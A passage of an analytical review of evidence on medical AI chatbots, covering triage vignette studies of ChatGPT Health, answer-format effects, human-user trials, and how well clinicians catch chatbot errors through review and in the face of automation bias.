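The prompt also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians set the answer key from clinical guidelines, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.90. They accepted only one letter for 30 vignettes and either of two neighboring letters for the other 30. The table gives the results for the vignettes with one correct letter.

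| Correct letter | Responses | Matched the key | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The headline finding was that in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' own institution, stated that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but added that the tool did well in textbook emergencies.

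### Two conditions behind the 52%

All 64 of those responses come from two scenarios. One patient has an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In a supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues give the results for each, and for four classic emergencies that they tested later:

| Scenario | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Total |
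|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 (0%) |
| All six | 18 of 96 | 15 of 96 | 33 of 192 (17%) |

The 52% under-triage rate is the average of 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. Adding the four classic emergencies lowers it to 17%, but neither figure is a rate for real users, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. If 10% of the emergencies that people bring to ChatGPT Health were asthma attacks like the one tested, 2% were ketoacidosis, and the chatbot recognized all the rest, it would under-triage about 9% of emergencies. If half were as hard for it as the asthma attack, it would under-triage at least 44%.

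The 16 variants of each vignette are so similar that they add little independent information. ChatGPT Health failed most of the time in only one of the six scenarios. Even if the six were a random sample of emergencies, the 95% interval for one in six would run from 3% to 56%, which includes both the 17% and the 52%. The team also ran the classic emergencies on January 27, possibly on a newer version of the chatbot.

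The under-triage rate also depends on the answer key. For 12 of the 30 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and a blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either C or D, and ChatGPT Health usually chose C. If they had also accepted C for the asthma attack, 5 of the remaining 160 emergency responses (3%) would count as under-triage.

There was good reason to make D the key when the vignette included measurements. The patient's carbon dioxide level was slightly high, which can mean that the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health picked this up but counted the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. The symptoms-only version doesn't mention carbon dioxide, but its key is still D.

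*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) scored 50 replies per chatbot to high-risk respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The test used newer models, different cases and a different answer key, so these rates don't show whether ChatGPT Health has improved.

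The 16 variants are more useful for comparisons, since each vignette serves as its own control. In vignettes with two acceptable letters, the chatbot's answer differed from its baseline in 13.3% of responses when someone had played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when no one had. Most of these changes were toward less urgent care, according to the abstract, but only 21 of 40 were. Nearly all the new answers were still acceptable. In vignettes with one correct letter, reassurance from family or friends made no significant difference to under-triage.

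### Would real patients get worse advice?

Ramaswamy and colleagues call their test conservative. They argue that a chatbot that misses 52% of emergencies when given clear information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages patients write.

Their own results only partly support this. Under-triage of the two emergencies was slightly lower without measurements (47%) than with them (56%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out information can make a chatbot more cautious. For ketoacidosis, under-triage fell from five of 16 responses with measurements to none without them, perhaps because the laboratory results looked mild enough to be reassuring.

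ChatGPT Health told 95% of patients with minor complaints who could have stayed at home that they should see a doctor when it had only their symptoms, compared with 34% when it also had their measurements. Few people have blood test results when they ask about a sore throat, so in ordinary use it may recommend unnecessary appointments more often than the average of 65%.

According to Pulse, a British medical news site, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and said it continuously updates the model. The objection about typical use is reasonable, but OpenAI would have to publish data from actual conversations to show that such use is safer. The updates are a reason to repeat the test.

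### Letters or free text?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the error rate came from the test's format. They first gave five leading models 17 scenarios, which they had generated with language models under a physician's direction. Each model picked a lettered answer to an exam-style prompt and replied in its own words to a patient-style message.

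Overall accuracy was 63.6% when the models had to choose a letter and 70.1% when they answered in free text. On the asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs with letter choices and in 100% of runs with free text. The other two models showed no difference between the formats. An early version of the paper concluded that the failures came from the answer format rather than the models' ability.

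The team then repeated the experiment with the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This time they separated the wording of the case from the form of the answer, and the advantage of free text disappeared:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Matched the key (60 vignettes) | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
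| Original prompt | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The last column covers the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that produced the original 52%. The 17% in the first row is unrelated to the 17% for the six pooled scenarios. Across all 60 vignettes, the format changed the score by no more than six points, while the rate for emergencies tripled.

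Two language models converted the free-text replies into letters. Every reply they counted as under-triage received a C, which means care within 24 to 48 hours, but the advice was typically more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the tested models told the patient to check glucose and ketones (acids in the blood) now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. The scale has no letter between C and "now", so advice to be seen today has to count as one or the other.

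In about 60% of all free-text replies, the advice depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a question. The test ended before the patient could answer. A physician reviewed 23 of the replies and considered 20 safe. On the most disputed cases, the physician agreed with the original key less than half the time, and did not think the asthma attack had to be an emergency.

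Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The two experiments differed in several ways. The first used sparser scenarios, and its free-text condition also removed the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), so the form of the answer wasn't the only change. The second experiment kept the facts the same.

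The prompt format can't explain ChatGPT Health's worst failure. With the original prompt for the asthma attack with measurements, all six models chose D in every run, while ChatGPT Health, tested in the same format, chose C in 13 of 16. A more likely cause is the smaller model behind ChatGPT Health or the way OpenAI had configured it. On the version with symptoms only, the six models also mostly chose C, which suggests that the vignette or its key was part of the problem there.

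The reply also has limits. The team tested models through an API, not ChatGPT Health itself, and used only the basic variant of each vignette. Only one physician checked the rewritten messages. The significance tests treated related vignettes as independent, so differences of three points between formats are uncertain. Converting free-text answers into letters also added errors that couldn't affect answers given directly as letters. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence that patients get worse advice in free text.

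A test through an API also misses features of the product, such as the banner with a crisis line's number that ChatGPT Health can display when someone mentions suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message had no laboratory results and in none when the message included normal results.

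The researchers describe the banner as inverted because it appeared more often for patients who had no method in mind. It appeared in 24% of responses for active suicidal thoughts without a method, 17% for active thoughts with a method, and 6% for passive thoughts, as the supplement groups them. A few scenarios account for these differences, so they are good evidence that the banner was inconsistent, but not that it followed a reversed pattern.

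### What the peer reviewers asked

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have answered the reply publicly, but the journal's peer-review file shows that they responded to some of the same objections before publication.

One reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and converting its replies into triage levels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues later did something close to this. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewer that requiring the chatbot to answer with a letter made the results reproducible and left less room for interpretation. They confirmed that they had tried no other prompts, and added the forced format to the paper's list of limitations.

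The same reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, so the team tested the four classic ones. After seeing the results, the reviewer wrote that the chatbot seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested, and that the 960 prompts did not count as separate tests if the variations barely affected the answers. The published paper includes the breakdown by condition, but its abstract still leads with the 52% figure.

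Another reviewer doubted that people in a true emergency would consult a chatbot when they could call an ambulance. The researchers answered that some will, since the tool is free and always available. Both are probably right, but the people who consult a chatbot are likely to be unsure whether they have an emergency. Stroke and severe allergic reactions may therefore be rarer among ChatGPT Health's users than among emergency patients generally, and unclear cases like the asthma attack may be more common.

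### Removing the right answer

The format of multiple-choice exams affects scores because the correct answer is always among the options. In March and April 2025, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", which became the new correct answer (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). A clinician checked the altered questions and kept 68 in which none of the remaining original options was right.

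All six models did worse on the altered questions:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 points |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 38 points |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, dropped by 26 to 37 points. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of the three had which drop.

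Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests that the models partly rely on familiar patterns. This is plausible, but the new questions are also harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to reject every specific option, whereas on the original question it only has to find the best one. Exam questions often call for the "most likely" diagnosis, so a model may reasonably pick the best of the remaining options instead. The study didn't have a group of doctors answer both versions, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from the extra difficulty.

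DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason before answering, lost the least accuracy on the altered questions. Companies have since replaced all six models, and the newer ones may lose less. The more important difference for patients is that they don't give a chatbot a list of options. A score on the original questions overstates how often a model would find the answer without that list. A score on the altered questions may understate it, because patients don't ask a chatbot to choose between three wrong diagnoses and "none of the other answers".

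### When people use the chatbot

None of these experiments involved anyone using a chatbot to make a decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August 21 and October 14, 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

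The participants chose among five levels of care: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care, and four others had supplied the list of relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

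| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

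Information was lost at two points. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they saw the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then named one in about a third of their final answers, so they passed on at most half of the correct suggestions. Part of the second loss may come from how the researchers counted, because a longer list has more chances to include a relevant condition, and the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation while participants listed 1.33.

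The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that up to about 48% of its answers included one. The chatbot groups and the control group did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which matters more for safety. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, and all groups tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of five points in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the chatbots made no difference.

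The trial's most striking figures, 95% and 34.5%, exaggerate how much of the problem lies with the users. The models on their own chose the right level of care in only 56% of cases, so participants who followed them perfectly would still have made many mistakes. For Llama 3, the gap between the model alone and its users was small enough to be due to chance.

### What the transcripts showed

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

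The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a person in the UK an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two models started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details.

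Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants kept, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the model's list at random. One participant explained a decision by saying the AI had seemed quite confident.

A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In the ChatGPT Health study, the average stated confidence was 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) found that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged. Each message in that study had to contain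 every fact needed for the right answer, whereas most participants in the trial left out needed facts in their first message.

### Exams and simulated patients as substitutes

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%.

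The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and consulted each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, clearly better than the real participants. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

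When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored about 3 points higher with GPT-4o and Llama 3, and about 2 points higher with Command R+. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores were unrelated to people's scores. These estimates are rough because they rest on only ten scenarios per model, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected much better results and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

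### Would newer models do better?

The trial's models were old when the paper appeared in 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with the models of late 2026. Higher exam scores alone would make little difference to the result. If a model already names a relevant condition 95% of the time when it is given all the details of a case, raising that to 100% would hardly help a person who leaves out half of the symptoms.

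Models that ask better questions could help more. Suppose a new model draws out enough information to name a relevant condition in 90% of conversations instead of 69%. If people still include only half of these correct suggestions in their final answers, 45% of those answers would name a relevant condition, up from about a third but no better than the control group. To do clearly better, the model would also have to make its main recommendation easier to recognize, for example by giving one clear instruction instead of a list of possibilities.

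In the free-text experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, many replies from current models included questions. Only a new trial can show whether people answer these questions and then follow the advice.

The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to role-play patients. Someone in pain knows the symptoms first-hand and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or confused. Real patients may therefore get more or less help from the same chatbots than the participants did. The comparison with the control group is more dependable than the percentages, because both groups were role-playing.

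### What each design can predict

| Design | What it can predict | What it can't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether a model lacks basic medical knowledge | What a person will learn from a conversation with it |
| Vignettes with a forced letter | How a change in the case affects the choice of letter | Advice that depends on an answer from the patient |
| Vignettes with free-text replies | What the first reply is likely to contain | What happens after the patient's next message |
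| Simulated patients | Some faults in a long conversation, such as contradictory advice | Which cases real people will get wrong |
| People acting out scenarios | Whether a chatbot helps people more than a search engine does | How ill people behave, and how often each kind of case arises |
| Patients followed in ordinary use | What people do after the advice, for that version and those users | Rare failures, unless the study is very large |

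Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose that researchers write the patient's answers in advance, a design between single vignettes and simulated patients. A chatbot could then ask whether the patient has a fever and get the same answer in every run. This would show whether its questions lead to the right advice, but not whether real patients would answer them as clearly.

Researchers can also use records of real cases, but these rarely come with a good answer key. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each triage level instead of writing a reply. The best models were right on 72.1% of 233 invented cases and matched an existing algorithm on 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. The algorithm may be wrong in some of the real cases, so the lower figure doesn't show that they are harder.

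Studies of patients' actual decisions avoid this problem if they record what care people sought and whether they needed it. Cotte and colleagues examined what care people planned to seek, and what they actually sought, after using an AI symptom checker (summarized by Xi, 2026, on *2 Minute Medicine*). The tool reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. A dedicated symptom checker may ask more structured questions than a general chatbot, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. People's plans can also change because their symptoms do, so researchers need a comparison group to measure the tool's effect.

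A study of real patients would have to be very large to measure how often a chatbot misses emergencies. Measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points requires about 140 emergencies. If one health conversation in 200 concerns an emergency, researchers would have to follow about 28,000 conversations and find out what was wrong with each patient. Vignettes will therefore probably remain the main source of evidence on rare emergencies, and researchers can make them more informative by using many different conditions instead of many variants of two.

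## What does human clinical review add, and what does it miss?

Clinicians review chatbot advice for two purposes. In an evaluation, they read a sample of answers to estimate how often and how badly the chatbot goes wrong. In supervised use, they check each piece of advice before anyone acts on it. People using a public chatbot at home usually have no clinician checking the replies, so evidence about supervised use doesn't apply to them.

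### Reviewing a sample of answers

Clinicians who read whole answers can find errors that a key doesn't list, as in the study by Draelos and colleagues. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), an oncologist reviewed ten AI answers and found that even systems with high scores had given wrong recommendations, left out necessary ones, made outdated claims or invented references. A clinician can also notice that the question leaves out important information, such as whether the patient is pregnant, and judge whether an error could cause harm.

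This kind of review is slow. The oncologist took 15 hours and 45 minutes to review ten answers, or about an hour and 35 minutes each. Putting an upper bound of 1% on the rate of unsafe answers would require reviewing 300 answers and finding all of them safe, which would take about 12 working weeks at that pace.

Researchers therefore have to choose which answers clinicians read. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but when errors are rare, reviewers spend most of their time on correct answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) combined random and targeted sampling. One model had checked claims about heart disease against guidelines and accepted 14,274 of them, and a second model disputed some of those. Experts then reviewed 100 of the accepted claims and found errors in 27.3% of the disputed ones and 2.2% of those sampled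 at random. Weighting the groups by size gives an overall error rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

The published figures imply that the second model disputed about 4% of the accepted claims and that these contained about a third of the errors, so reviewing only the disputed claims would miss the other two-thirds. Targeted review finds errors quickly, but researchers still need the random sample to estimate how many are left.

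The experts found five errors, all small departures from the guidelines. Two answers, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics usually miss wrong thresholds. A reviewer who doesn't look up the guideline will probably miss them too.

Models can also search for possible errors and leave the checking to clinicians. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *One note in three* on notes from three AI scribes. Repeated searches produced 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. By this count, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. Two clinicians checked separate blind samples and upheld 32 of 33 surviving findings. This is good evidence that the reported errors are real, but the count excludes any errors the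 models never proposed, so the true rate may be higher.

### Blinding reviewers and settling disputes

Reviewers should not see the chatbot's name or any earlier mark. They also need specific questions, such as whether the advice could harm the patient, because general satisfaction can be misleading. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated how GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, answered their clinical questions. The physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant.

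The physicians' median rating was 4 out of 5 both when they knew the source and when they didn't. But the two stages also used different questions, and physicians operated the chatbots in one stage while researchers did in the other, so the equal medians don't show that blinding is unnecessary.

A third clinician can settle disputes between two reviewers, just as adjudicators do for a key. If the two read each answer independently, researchers can also estimate how many errors both missed. If one reviewer finds a errors, the other finds b, and m of these are the same, then

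estimated total = a × b ÷ m

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, the estimate is too low.

### What remains after a clinician checks every answer

The catch rate is the share of unsafe answers that a reviewer stops or corrects. If u is the share of answers that are unsafe and c is the catch rate, then

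unsafe share after review = u × (1 − c)

If 5% of answers are unsafe and reviewers catch 70% of those, 1.5% of all answers remain unsafe, or 15 in every 1,000. If reviewers caught 90%, 0.5% would remain unsafe, and if they caught 35%, 3.25% would.

A hospital can measure what share of unsafe chatbot answers its clinicians catch by mixing known unsafe answers into the ones they normally review, with a safeguard to keep any they miss from reaching a patient. A small test leaves much uncertainty. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted answers, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 48% to 85%. If 5% of all the chatbot's answers are unsafe, between 0.7% and 2.6% of all answers would be unsafe and missed by reviewers. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual.

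Reviewers can make good answers worse, for example by deleting a necessary warning. If they turn a share s of the safe answers into unsafe ones, the formula becomes

unsafe share after review = u × (1 − c) + (1 − u) × s

If 5% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and reviewers correct 70% of those, 1.5% of all answers remain unsafe. That share rises to about 2.5% if the reviewers also make 1% of the safe answers unsafe. If they do this to more than 3.7% of the safe answers, the advice is less safe after review than before. The limit is lower for safer chatbots. It is 0.7% for a chatbot that gives unsafe advice only 1% of the time, if reviewers still correct 70% of its unsafe answers.

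An error that a reviewer catches may still go unfixed, especially if the reviewer sends the case back to the model. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested this on three sets of clinical cases. Structured corrections resolved 67% to 79% of the original errors by the next checkpoint, while simply rejecting the model's decision resolved 16% to 32%. But new, potentially unsafe problems followed 28% to 33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16% of cases in which nobody intervened.

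If clinicians send back the 35 unsafe answers they caught and the model fixes 74% of them, about nine are still unsafe. Together with the 15 they missed, that leaves 24 unsafe answers out of 1,000, before counting any new problems. Clinicians can avoid the model's failed fixes by rewriting the answers themselves, but that takes longer.

### When clinicians and models make the same mistakes

A clinician's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate, because the cases that a model gets wrong may also be hard for clinicians. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this before they adopt a model. Clinicians and the model would diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital would compare their errors. The paper gives a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases:

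| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 60 (80%) of the 75 cases the model gets wrong. They are therefore unlikely to catch more than 80% of the model's errors, even if the model never influences them. If the clinicians' errors were independent of the model's, both would be wrong in about seven cases instead of 15.

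Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This threshold would be hard to apply because, by their calculation, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts settle the right answer in that many cases, though a smaller audit can still reveal a large overlap in errors.

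### Do clinicians accept wrong advice?

The calculation above assumes that clinicians keep their own judgment after they see the model's answer, but often they don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June 20 and August 15, 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

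The physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three vignettes without planted errors, so the difference on the other three was probably larger. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the rest couldn't have been misled by it.

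The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also doesn't show how often ChatGPT-4o makes such errors, because the researchers planted them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to calculate a catch rate. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After seeing an answer with citations from a search-based system that used Llama-4 Scout, they could change their own answers. The study wasn't randomized, but each physician's first answer shows what they would have chosen without help. The table is calculated from the published counts for the 736 decisions.

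| | AI answer right (644) | AI answer wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right after seeing the AI answer | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

When the AI answer was wrong, the physicians' final answer was right only 34% of the time. Chanda and colleagues report a higher figure, 64.6%, but it covers only the 48 decisions in which the physician's initial answer was right.

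The AI raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so a patient would have done better on average with its answer than with the physician's final one. The physicians rejected some of the AI's wrong answers but more often failed to adopt its right ones. They were answering exam-style questions rather than looking for dangerous advice, so they could catch errors at a quite different rate when supervising the AI.

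Citations made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians who had started out right kept their own answer in 8 of 23 decisions (35%) when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 (92%) when they saw no support. The difference is large, though it rests on only 48 decisions. A reviewer who only checks whether an answer has a plausible source may therefore be easier to mislead.

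Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

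Clinicians can also miss automated errors when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Warnings can reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a colored accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the other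 models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that models naturally share. If all three share ChatGPT's mistake, they will rate it as accurate and the physician will get no warning.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

Like a model grader, a clinician can check every statement in an answer and still miss what it leaves out. Suppose a chatbot recommends an antibiotic for a woman with a urinary infection, gives the right dose and advises her to drink more. The reviewer can check the drug, the dose and the advice on fluids, but may not think to ask whether she is pregnant or has a fever, because the answer mentions neither. Either could change the treatment.

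Clinicians can fail to act because a system didn't prompt them, which research on automation bias counts as an error of omission. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes this error and says that heavy workloads and time pressure make automation bias more likely. *Black Box Warning* quotes earlier research suggesting that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. This matters for chatbot advice because omissions caused most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test by Wu and colleagues.

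Clinicians can check for omissions in the AI's assessment by writing their own before they read it. Anything that appears only in the clinician's assessment may be something the AI missed. Amoei and colleagues recommend this order for every case. It takes longer, and it doesn't help with anything the clinician also forgot.

The evidence is mixed on whether physicians do better when they consult an AI before or after writing their own answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 70 US physicians and a customized GPT-4, run between December 2024 and January 2025. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the researchers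 planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial shows how well physicians use mostly good advice and provides little evidence about which order helps them reject bad advice.

The AI may also copy the clinician. In the AI-second group, the physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial, in which the model repeated all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore collect both before showing either one to the physician or the AI.

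### Physicians with and without AI in the NOHARM trial

Wu and colleagues tested whether AI helps physicians manage the difficult cases in NOHARM. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians in the United States each wrote plans for six cases, for a total of 606 responses. In this crossover design, every physician worked on two cases under each of three conditions, in varying order:

- conventional resources, such as internet search and medical reference works, but no AI tools;
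- a chat with GPT-5.4;
- any resource, including other chatbots and clinical AI products.

The researchers scored the plans using the same severity-weighted F1 they used for the AI systems' answers. Average scores were significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Each physician took part in all three conditions, so differences in skill between physicians can't easily explain the result.

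The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some physicians hardly used the assistant. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per response in the 222 responses where they messaged it at least once. Physicians who used AI scored higher than those who didn't, but use wasn't randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the assistant, evidently because each had thought of things the other missed.

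This calculation may overstate the benefit for patients, because NOHARM's strict scoring also counts omissions that would matter little in practice. The physicians used the AI as an adviser, so the trial doesn't measure how well they would check a finished answer.

Earlier trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two by Goh and colleagues. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the other, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with conventional resources scored 75%. Both groups with AI scored higher, but neither beat the AI alone, which scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract.

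Physicians can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomized study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet its advice didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

### Models that review other models

Wu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could do the reviewing. In different tests, a model revised its own answer, revised another model's answer, or combined several independent answers. Adding models didn't always help. The result depended mostly on the strength of the model that produced the final version, so a weak final reviewer could make a better model's answer worse.

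Answers also scored 2.6 points higher on average when a model from a different company reviewed them than when a model reviewed its own, probably because the models missed different things. The gain is small, and a model graded all the answers, so some of it could reflect a style that the grader scores more highly.

Models from different companies may share many errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 vignettes in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. A physician may therefore catch mistakes that several models make, even if the physician is less accurate overall. Model review is best at checking large numbers of answers cheaply and choosing which ones a clinician should read.

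### Supervised use in clinics

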